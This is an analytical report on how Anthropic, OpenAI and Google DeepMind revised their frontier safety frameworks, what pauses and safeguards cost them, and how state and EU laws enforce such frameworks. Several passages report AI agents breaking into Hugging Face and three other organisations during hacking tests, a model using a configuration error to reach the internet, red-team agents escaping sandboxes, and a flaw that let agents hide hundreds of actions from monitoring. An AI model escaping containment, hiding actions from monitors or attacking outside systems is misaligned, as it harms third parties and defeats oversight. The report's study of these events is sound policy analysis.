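Google DeepMind's revisions mostly filled gaps. In February 2025, the company recommended a security level for each threshold, which its first framework had not done, and added an approach to models that might deceive their overseers. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. The two developers had access to much the same research but moved in opposite directions on a similar risk, so it is hard to attribute both changes to what the industry had learned.

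### The changes sorted

| Developer and date | Change | Direction | How outsiders could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Ability to self-copy leads to more tests instead of ASL-3 | Weaker | Changelog, with reasons |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Longer testing interval; fixed safety margin dropped | Weaker | Changelog and web page |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Stronger | Changelog |
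| Anthropic, October 2024 | Wider escape clause | Weaker | Comparing the texts |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Deadline for the next level's tests dropped | Weaker | Changelog only |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stronger | Changelog and web page |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Weaker | Changelog and web page |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause or to stop state hackers | Weaker | Announcement |
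| Anthropic, February 2026 | Roadmap, Risk Reports and some external review | Stronger | Announcement |
| Anthropic, by July 2026 | No promise to notify the US government or rehearse pauses | Weaker | Comparing the texts |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Freedom to pause made explicit | Neutral | Web page and changelog |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Trust may demand an external review | Stronger | Web page and changelog |
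| Anthropic, July 2026 | Steady overall progress can't meet the AI-research threshold | Weaker | Changelog, with reasons |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must disclose each redaction | Stronger | Changelog |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed | Weaker | Announcement |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Low and Medium levels removed | Mostly neutral | Announcement |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fewer tests of fine-tuned models | Weaker, on Adler's reading | A former employee |
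| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security level for each threshold | Stronger | Announcement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New threshold for manipulation | Stronger | Announcement |

Apart from the two new thresholds, Anthropic strengthened its duties to report and to allow outside review, and mostly weakened its duties to test, secure or hold back a model. The revisions therefore reduced the part of the policy that could have become very expensive, since a halt can lose months of revenue while a report takes up staff time. Counting the rows would be misleading because many of them could be split or merged.

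Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online and attaches a changelog to each new one, so it has been more open than the word "quietly" suggests. But it has documented some of the largest changes least thoroughly. By May 2026, it had linked marked-up comparisons for Versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but a list of deleted duties would still be useful. Without one, readers have to compare two long documents to find out what Version 3.0 removed.

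### The dispute over whether the policy was binding

Holden Karnofsky, who by then had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, defended it in a post. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have believed Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other developers did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he thought some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work.

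Commenters on the post objected that the impression had come from Anthropic's own staff. One said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold the company to account. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The conversations were mostly private, so outsiders can't resolve this part of the dispute.

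The published texts are better evidence, and they support Karnofsky only in part. Version 1.0 did set out a procedure for revisions, but its escape clause covered an extreme emergency, a much narrower condition than competitors failing to make similar commitments. Anthropic added the wider clause in October 2024, in a footnote. The company used much firmer language elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. A reader in 2023 had good reason to expect a pause even if some rivals were careless.

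Part of the argument was about what counts as a commitment. A defender of the old policy pointed out that it had stated clear conditions for a pause, and that changing them later did not make them unclear at the time. His opponent answered that the most important condition, whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea, was unwritten. On that view, a promise that a company can withdraw at will isn't a promise. This is too strong, since a company can suffer for withdrawing a promise.

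Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would keep its promise to pause, so they were less troubled than others when the company dropped it. They argue that Anthropic had three options if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It could keep the promise and fall behind competitors. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they think was best. Their list leaves out a more limited promise, such as a delay of fixed length regardless of what competitors did, which would have capped Anthropic's losses while keeping some form of unconditional pause.

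Williams and Freund also see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took a danger seriously and might have moved governments to act. A report that admits to high risk while justifying the model's release will not have the same effect. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Williams and Freund argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to be campaigning harder for regulation than it is.

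According to Williams and Freund, one of Anthropic's arguments for the rewrite was that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. If so, the promise was costly enough that it could bias the company's judgement about its own models. Sceptics had predicted that kind of pressure, but it is also evidence against the claim that the promises cost nothing.

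Losing trust also harms a developer, though little of the harm is visible. Some people told Anthropic that they would now trust its new commitments less. Investors seem to have been less bothered, since Anthropic later announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It is unknown how much the company would have raised had it kept the old promise, but the investment gives no sign that the change greatly hurt its fundraising.

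### Whether revisions come just before the cost

If developers revise their frameworks to avoid costs, the changes that weaken a framework should come shortly before a threshold would have applied and affect the duty about to take effect. The table gives the time between change and threshold for five of Anthropic's changes and for OpenAI's rewrite.

| Change | Next relevant event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
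| Self-copying checkpoint, 15 October 2024 | ASL-3 safeguards first applied, 22 May 2025 | 219 days |
| Deadline for the next tests dropped, 31 March 2025 | The same | 52 days |
| More insiders excluded, 14 May 2025 | The same | 8 days |
| Promise to pause removed, 24 February 2026 | AI-research threshold declared met, 10 November 2026 | 259 days |
| AI-research threshold narrowed, 8 July 2026 | The same | 125 days |
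| OpenAI's new framework, April 2025 | High safeguards first applied in biology, July 2025 | About 3 months |

The two changes from the spring of 2025 fit the suspicion best. Both came within two months of ASL-3, and both removed something that ASL-3 would have made due. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the eight-day gap. Anthropic revised the policy three times in the 889 days before Version 3.0, so a day picked at random from that period had only about a 3% chance of falling within eight days after a revision. (This overstates the case a little, because the eight-day window was chosen after seeing the gap.)

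The same test shows almost nothing about 2026 because Anthropic revised so often. Between 24 February and 8 July, it issued a new version roughly every five weeks, and about 85% of the days in that period fell within 30 days after a revision. Almost any event would therefore have looked suspiciously close to one.

The evidence that OpenAI rewrote its framework to avoid the cost of High safeguards is mixed. The rewrite came three months before the company first needed those safeguards, but persuasion had nothing to do with that need, and the new framework kept the main duty, which was to have safeguards for High models.

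Ruling out chance doesn't establish a motive, since an honest company may also discover the flaws in a security standard only when it has to implement it. In May 2025, Anthropic may have believed that insiders mattered little at ASL-3, found that it wasn't ready to stop them, or both. Its published reasons are consistent with either explanation.

Anthropic's handling of the most expensive duty, the ASL-3 safeguards, counts against a purely cynical reading of the revisions. In the spring of 2025 it could have raised the ASL-3 threshold and released Opus 4 under the old safeguards. Instead it loosened two of the conditions around ASL-3 and then applied the safeguards before it had shown that the model needed them. Karnofsky says he had been pressing for the change made in Version 3.0 for about a year. If so, Version 3.0 was not a hurried response to the Opus 4.6 results.

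Two internal facts would be more informative than any public date: when someone at Anthropic first proposed each change, and whether the company would have passed under the old rule on the day the new one took effect. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, and it could ask the reviewer to answer both questions.

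## What developers paid when thresholds were reached

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reached thresholds in their frameworks, and both spent money or gave up time around those dates. Most of what outsiders know about the cost comes from the companies, which usually report it in weeks or as a percentage of computing power, not in dollars. An expense counts as a cost of the framework only if the developer would otherwise have avoided it. OpenAI incurred some of its largest costs after an accident, and Anthropic accepted a long delay that no rule seems to have required.

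### ASL-3 and the price of filters

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it relied on the security controls mentioned earlier and on filters against misuse. It has not published what the security work cost.

The filters are easier to price because they use computing power whenever someone uses the model. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are AI models that read requests and answers and block those that would help with a dangerous weapon. Anthropic's researchers reported in January 2025 that the first version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, they reported that an improved version added about 1% and refused 0.05%.

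For a service that costs $1bn a year to run, the annual cost of the extra computing would fall from $237m to about $10m. Refusals would fall from about 3,800 to 500 per million requests. These are research results, so the filters on Claude Opus 4 may have cost more or less. But they suggest that a safeguard can be expensive when a developer first needs it and cheap soon afterwards. A developer that abandons a promise because of the first estimate may be avoiding a cost that would have lasted a year.

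Anthropic's framework probably caused part of this spending. Since October 2024 it had required the company to argue that each new model was far enough from every threshold, so doubt about Opus 4 was enough to call for ASL-3. But Anthropic's other commitments would have called for some of the same work even if it had dropped the RSP. In an overview of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2025) found "considerable overlap" in what the various frameworks required for safety and security.

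### OpenAI's High ratings

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and more security controls. It applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent the following month. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI did not publish what either decision cost, and no delay to either release is publicly known.

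The framework required these safeguards before release, so some of the spending on them was probably a cost of complying with it. But OpenAI had other reasons to pay for them, since a model that helped someone commit a serious crime would have hurt its business.

OpenAI's costs kept growing after its first High rating in cybersecurity because it strengthened its protections with each launch. For GPT-5.6, it added detectors that look for misuse in the model's internal activity. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra, which it rated Critical, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High. OpenAI evidently did a good deal of further work between the two models, though refusal rates can't be converted into money.

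### The delayed release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic revealed Mythos, one of its best models, in April 2026 but withheld all models of that class from general release, partly because they were too good at getting past cyber defences (Fortune, 2026). It released one of them, Fable 5, on 9 June. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in Tech Trenches).

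The four-month delay was longer than any delay of known length later that year. It also seems to have been voluntary. Anthropic cited the model's hacking ability, whereas it had activated ASL-3 because of biological weapons and later declared its other threshold met because of automated research.

Anthropic also lost some goodwill over the safeguards. When it released Fable 5, it quietly downgraded certain requests, and it changed course within days after users complained.

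Amodei counts such decisions in Anthropic's favour, writing that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't. He adds that circumstances outsiders don't see can force its decisions. A company with too few chips to serve a large new model, for instance, would lose little by releasing it late. Nothing public shows that this happened with Mythos, but in estimating the lost lead, Amodei assumes that Anthropic could have sold the model widely in February.

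### GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's costs in the summer of 2026 are hard to attribute because two events happened close together. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach.

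Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also did no reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

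OpenAI first responded to Astra's test results on 7 August, when it paused all internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Its framework required a halt until it had specified safeguards. Because OpenAI listed the controls in the same announcement, that halt could end almost immediately.

Moving the work onto systems that met the new standard took longer. On 18 August, OpenAI said a "significant number" of tasks were still waiting to be moved, and safety and alignment work would go first. It said the whole effort had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI did not say how much money the effort cost, but it did estimate the cost of monitoring.

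Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and said the figure varied a lot between tasks.

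The 20% applies only to the work OpenAI monitors, so The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* overstated it by calling it "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". OpenAI hasn't published what share of its computing power that work uses, but if it were a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to the total. Anthropic's filters became much cheaper within a year, so an estimate from the first weeks of a monitoring system may not hold for long.

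OpenAI also delayed its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra. It restarted the run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI said it had held the larger runs for longer than the two-week pause. The Insider, a Russian news site summarising The Guardian's coverage, reported that OpenAI would not tell reporters when the slowdown had begun or would end. If the hold on the largest run began no earlier than 21 July, it lasted at most about five and a half weeks.

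At launch, OpenAI sold Astra widely but gave its most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, with more defenders to follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected "more friction than we ultimately intend". It has not said how much revenue it lost by limiting the advanced cyber features, which may be among the model's most valuable.

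### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a previously unknown flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses before training resumed.

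Outsiders have confirmed only part of the repair work. In an earlier pilot review, METR and the research group Redwood found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

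OpenAI said the September pause came at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard. It didn't give a figure, and competitors could hardly confirm one. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged such costs. Both companies have also asked for common rules that would slow their rivals, so they have a reason to stress what they lose by slowing down alone.

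While that pause was still in force, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. This could be OpenAI's most expensive decision of the year. A company can keep selling its existing models during a training pause, but a shelved model earns nothing, and OpenAI had already paid to train this one. The loss depends on how soon it can release a repaired version and how many customers would have paid more for the new model than for Astra.

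### Anthropic's pauses and its delay of pretraining

In mid-August, Anthropic took the opposite position to OpenAI, arguing that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it announced that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments (sets of simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. A month before that announcement, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them internet access.

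Anthropic's longest training delay was at least six weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related work. Those teams' loss of staff may matter as much as the delay, because replacing 100 specialists is harder than rescheduling a training run.

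Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety work isn't good enough by January.

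Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of what the delay cost. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which suggests investors did not see the delay as a loss. But index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, according to Tech Trenches, and attentive investors already knew about the delay because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic listed the delay there among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Because a company can be liable for false statements in a prospectus, the disclosure is better evidence of a real delay than an essay would be.

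Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones is probably much less of a burden. Its researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, and safety work is exempt. If the new model would make capability research 10% faster, each wait would set that research back by a little over a day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Amodei had previously called for 60 days, which on the same assumption would set it back by about five and a half days. The delay would be much longer if a new model made research several times faster, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

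### How much time the developers lost

The delays were long compared with the time between launches. Six weeks is nearly as long as the 48 days between Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its release of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. But a delay to pretraining is better compared with the longer gap between generations, because models released a few weeks apart are often improved versions of one pretrained model. Anthropic also kept releasing products while it prepared for the new run, so the delay had not visibly cost it any sales by November.

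OpenAI's pauses were shorter but came close together. Between the disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July and the restart on 1 October, OpenAI stopped some or all of its frontier RL training for at least 25 of 72 days, assuming the two-week pause fell entirely within that period. That is more than a third, and the true figure is higher because OpenAI kept its largest run paused for longer than two weeks. It still released Astra during this period, 27 days after it first said that the model might be Critical. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot calculate how late Astra was.

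Much of OpenAI's other research seems to have continued. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company announced its pauses at about that time. The count gives small and huge experiments equal weight, and researchers who couldn't start large runs may have run more small ones. Even so, the record high suggests that the pauses mainly affected the largest and riskiest work and that researchers still had plenty to do.

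A week's delay may also set a developer back further than it used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks without any progress would set the company back as far as twelve weeks would have in 2025. Delaying one training run stops only part of the work, so the setback should be smaller.

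### Which costs the frameworks caused

A developer might accept a cost because its framework requires it, because an accident exposed a weakness, or because its managers think it wise. The table lists the best-supported reason for each cost.

| Cost | Size or duration | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Filters added about 24% to running costs in the first version, 1% in the improved one | Framework |
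| OpenAI's High safeguards | No figure | Framework, in part |
| Anthropic holding back Mythos | About four months | Management's choice |
| OpenAI's two-week RL pause | 14 days | Mainly the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI's stricter controls on Astra | Some work still paused after 11 days | Framework |
| OpenAI's new monitoring | About 20% of the computing power it monitors | Mainly the breach; the framework for some of Astra's |
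| OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run | More than two weeks, until 28 August | Both |
| Limits on Astra's cyber features | Open-ended | Framework, probably |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Incident |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Test results and staff concerns; the framework's role is unclear |
| Anthropic's paused RL environments | Several weeks | Probably the break-ins during tests |
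| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks | Management's choice |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per frontier model | Management's choice |

OpenAI's explanations for slowing down over the summer are not entirely consistent. On 18 August, it cited both the breach and Astra's test results, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the same day that the company denied simply reacting to the breach. But on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its training systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also linked the slowdown to a model's escape from its sandbox.

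OpenAI's monitoring rules separate the costs of the breach from those of the framework more clearly than these statements do. The company now monitors all RL training and tests involving tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The breach can explain why the rule covers Sol, because the model that escaped was not being monitored, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do. A Critical rating for Astra can't explain it, since OpenAI had rated Sol only High. On 7 August, OpenAI extended monitoring to everything Astra does with tools, including ordinary use inside the company. It said it did this because Astra might be Critical, so that part of the cost belongs to the framework.

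The breach and the framework also both gave OpenAI reason to do much of the same work. The framework required OpenAI to secure Astra's training from 7 August regardless of the breach, but OpenAI would have had to repair research systems that its own agents had used to attack another company even without a framework. The framework therefore probably added a fraction of the "great cost" OpenAI described, mostly for measures specific to Astra.

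The breach also suggests that OpenAI had spent too little on safeguards earlier. Its later tests indicated that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the attack, but it hadn't applied them to the test where the attack happened. OpenAI saved some computing power by not monitoring such tests, then lost weeks of training. The framework didn't prevent this because its requirements for High models applied mainly to release and were ambiguous about use inside the company.

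Of these cases, Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the least likely to have been required by a written commitment. Anthropic had decided to delay by 26 October, when its latest published assessment was that it had not met the threshold for automated research. It did not declare the threshold met until 10 November, so the threshold could hardly have obliged it to wait. Even after that, a duty to delay would have depended on what Anthropic knew about its competitors, and the company has not said that any of the relevant conditions applied. Amodei describes the actions in his essay as "voluntary and unilateral".

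The RSP may still have influenced the decision. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects under the policy, and the prospectus gave protection against theft of the model's weights as the reason for the delay. But those plans did not require Anthropic to postpone a training run. A voluntary delay shows that a company's managers will accept a loss for safety under the conditions at the time, but not that they would keep a written promise to do so after changing their minds.

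In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that companies should slow the growth of its abilities so that work on the risks could keep up. That is a judgement about the whole field, and he could have reached it without a threshold or a policy.

### Whether the frameworks made the pauses possible

Defenders of frameworks can reply that it is too narrow to consider only what the rules required. A company that has spent two years defining dangerous abilities, testing for them and planning its response may find it easier to stop, even when no clause requires it. The framework would then deserve some credit for voluntary pauses and for the response to accidents.

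OpenAI's handling of Astra offers some evidence that defining thresholds in advance speeds up decisions. The company already had a written description of a Critical model and tests to compare with it, and it paused non-compliant work the day after it concluded that Astra might qualify. Without a definition, its staff might have spent those weeks arguing about whether the results mattered. The procedure seems to have worked even though OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in late July.

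OpenAI itself also said on 7 August that the framework had "already guided us through other capability transitions", and gave its preparations for biology in June 2025 as the example. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. In a later policy statement, OpenAI promised to slow or stop systems that it couldn't make safe, "as we have done before and as required".

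This public testimony is fairly general and comes from a company with a reputation to protect. No official has described a meeting in which colleagues wanted to proceed and the framework stopped them. Such an account would be much stronger evidence, especially from someone who had lost the argument.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* describes OpenAI's 2025 preparations for biological risks as "a precedent for the framework biting". The precedent is limited because the High threshold required safeguards but no halt in development, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent the following month. The article also expresses doubt that OpenAI's restraint will last under commercial pressure.

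Anthropic's history also suggests that developers can delay a model without a framework. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. That was before it published the RSP, and the delay was longer than its hold on Mythos or its planned delay of pretraining. Anthropic was much smaller then, so six months of lost sales would have cost it less in dollars.

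Developers may also hold back to keep their staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Several senior people had already left, including its head of safety systems, although Axios doesn't say that they left over safety. If Freedman is right, OpenAI's managers were weighing a pause against the loss of people they could not easily replace. A framework could add to the pressure from staff, since employees can point to a written promise when they object. They can also object without one, as OpenAI's researchers may have done over GPT-6.1 Astra.

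The defenders' argument leaves out the cost of testing. Companies run hacking tests partly to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and several of the accidents in 2026 happened during such tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one. Anthropic had to go through 141,000 test runs to find its three break-ins, and Google and Meta disclosed similar accidents. Developers would probably test for hacking ability without a framework, because customers want to know what a model can do. But some of their spending on isolation and monitoring went towards making it safe to test for the dangers the frameworks describe.

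## What breaking a framework costs under the law

When Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, a developer that broke its framework risked harming its reputation and losing staff and customers, but no law set a fine specifically for doing so. California has allowed such fines since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later, and the European Union can fine developers under its AI Act. These laws raise the cost of breaking a framework, but the American fines are small, and a developer can often avoid them by changing its framework first.

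### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a company fails to comply with its own framework, fails to report a serious safety incident, or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

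The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it sets its thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using models internally. But SB 53 doesn't set a threshold or require a particular safeguard. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires companies to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could address outside assessment, one of the ten topics, by explaining that it doesn't use any.

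SB 53 requires a company to review its framework at least once a year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the law sets no standard it must meet.

A company whose framework requires a month of expert testing before each release risks a fine of up to $1 million if it skips the testing while that requirement stands, but it can comply with the law by first deleting the requirement and publishing its reasons. SB 53's 30-day window for publishing changes may make this even easier, since a company might loosen a rule, release a model and publish the new text four weeks later. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework, by contrast, required the company to publish a change before acting on it. The Attorney General could argue that the old text binds a company until it publishes a new one,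 but the wording of SB 53 doesn't settle whether it does.

Under SB 53, a company can still abandon its commitments, but only openly. Anthropic praised the law in a December 2025 post for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

Earlier drafts set a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits starting in 2030. According to the committee's analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty to $1 million and dropped the audit requirement, among other changes made to address opponents' concerns.

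### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's ten topics and its 30-day rule, but companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both amounts were ten times higher before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new state office can write rules to implement the act and consider asking for more information. New York could therefore demand fuller frameworks without passing another law, although this power seems better suited to requiring disclosure than safeguards.

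Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, with the same maximum penalties as New York. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists much the same topics for a framework as California and New York require. Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit makes it harder to hide a breach but does much less about a weak framework, because an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework has little to report if the framework requires little.

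The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever they promise in their own frameworks. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and its safety chapter requires signatories to have a framework. Signatories must always consider four risks, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A template that METR (2025) based mainly on the chapter also has sections on how the developer decides that a risk is acceptable and when it expects its models to reach higher risk tiers.

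The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

A developer might avoid a fine in California by weakening its framework, but it would still have a duty under EU law to reduce systemic risks. California's Attorney General can point to a commitment in the framework that the company broke. The Commission may find a case harder to prove, because it may have to show that the company's safeguards were inadequate for a danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

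| Law | Position in December 2026 | Minimum content of a framework | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Ten topics, with no safety standard | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same ten topics, "in detail" | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Similar topics | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
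| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Four risks that signatories must always consider | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

In December 2026, only California and the EU can fine a developer under these rules. California's law, SB 53, might not last, because it does not apply where federal law preempts it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that a White House executive order sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

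### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and keep the RSP as its "voluntary safety policy". OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU framework. OpenAI has also kept its Preparedness Framework.

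The companies give practical reasons for this. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on far larger harms. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its RSP for dangers such as existential threats, and wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures. The documents also cover different risks. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the risks its compliance framework covers, but the RSP has no threshold for either.

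Keeping the legal framework in a separate document also affects which promises a state can enforce. Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the RSP 54 days after SB 53 took effect. The 30-day rule apparently didn't apply, because Anthropic had already named another document as its legal framework. It explained the main changes anyway, but it would also have had to justify dropping the less publicised duties if the RSP had been its legal framework and those changes were material.

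OpenAI's compliance document is looser than its voluntary Preparedness Framework in at least one important respect, because it doesn't explicitly repeat the halt that the framework requires for Critical models. Under the compliance document, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it won't release a model whose risk is too high unless it judges that further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk.

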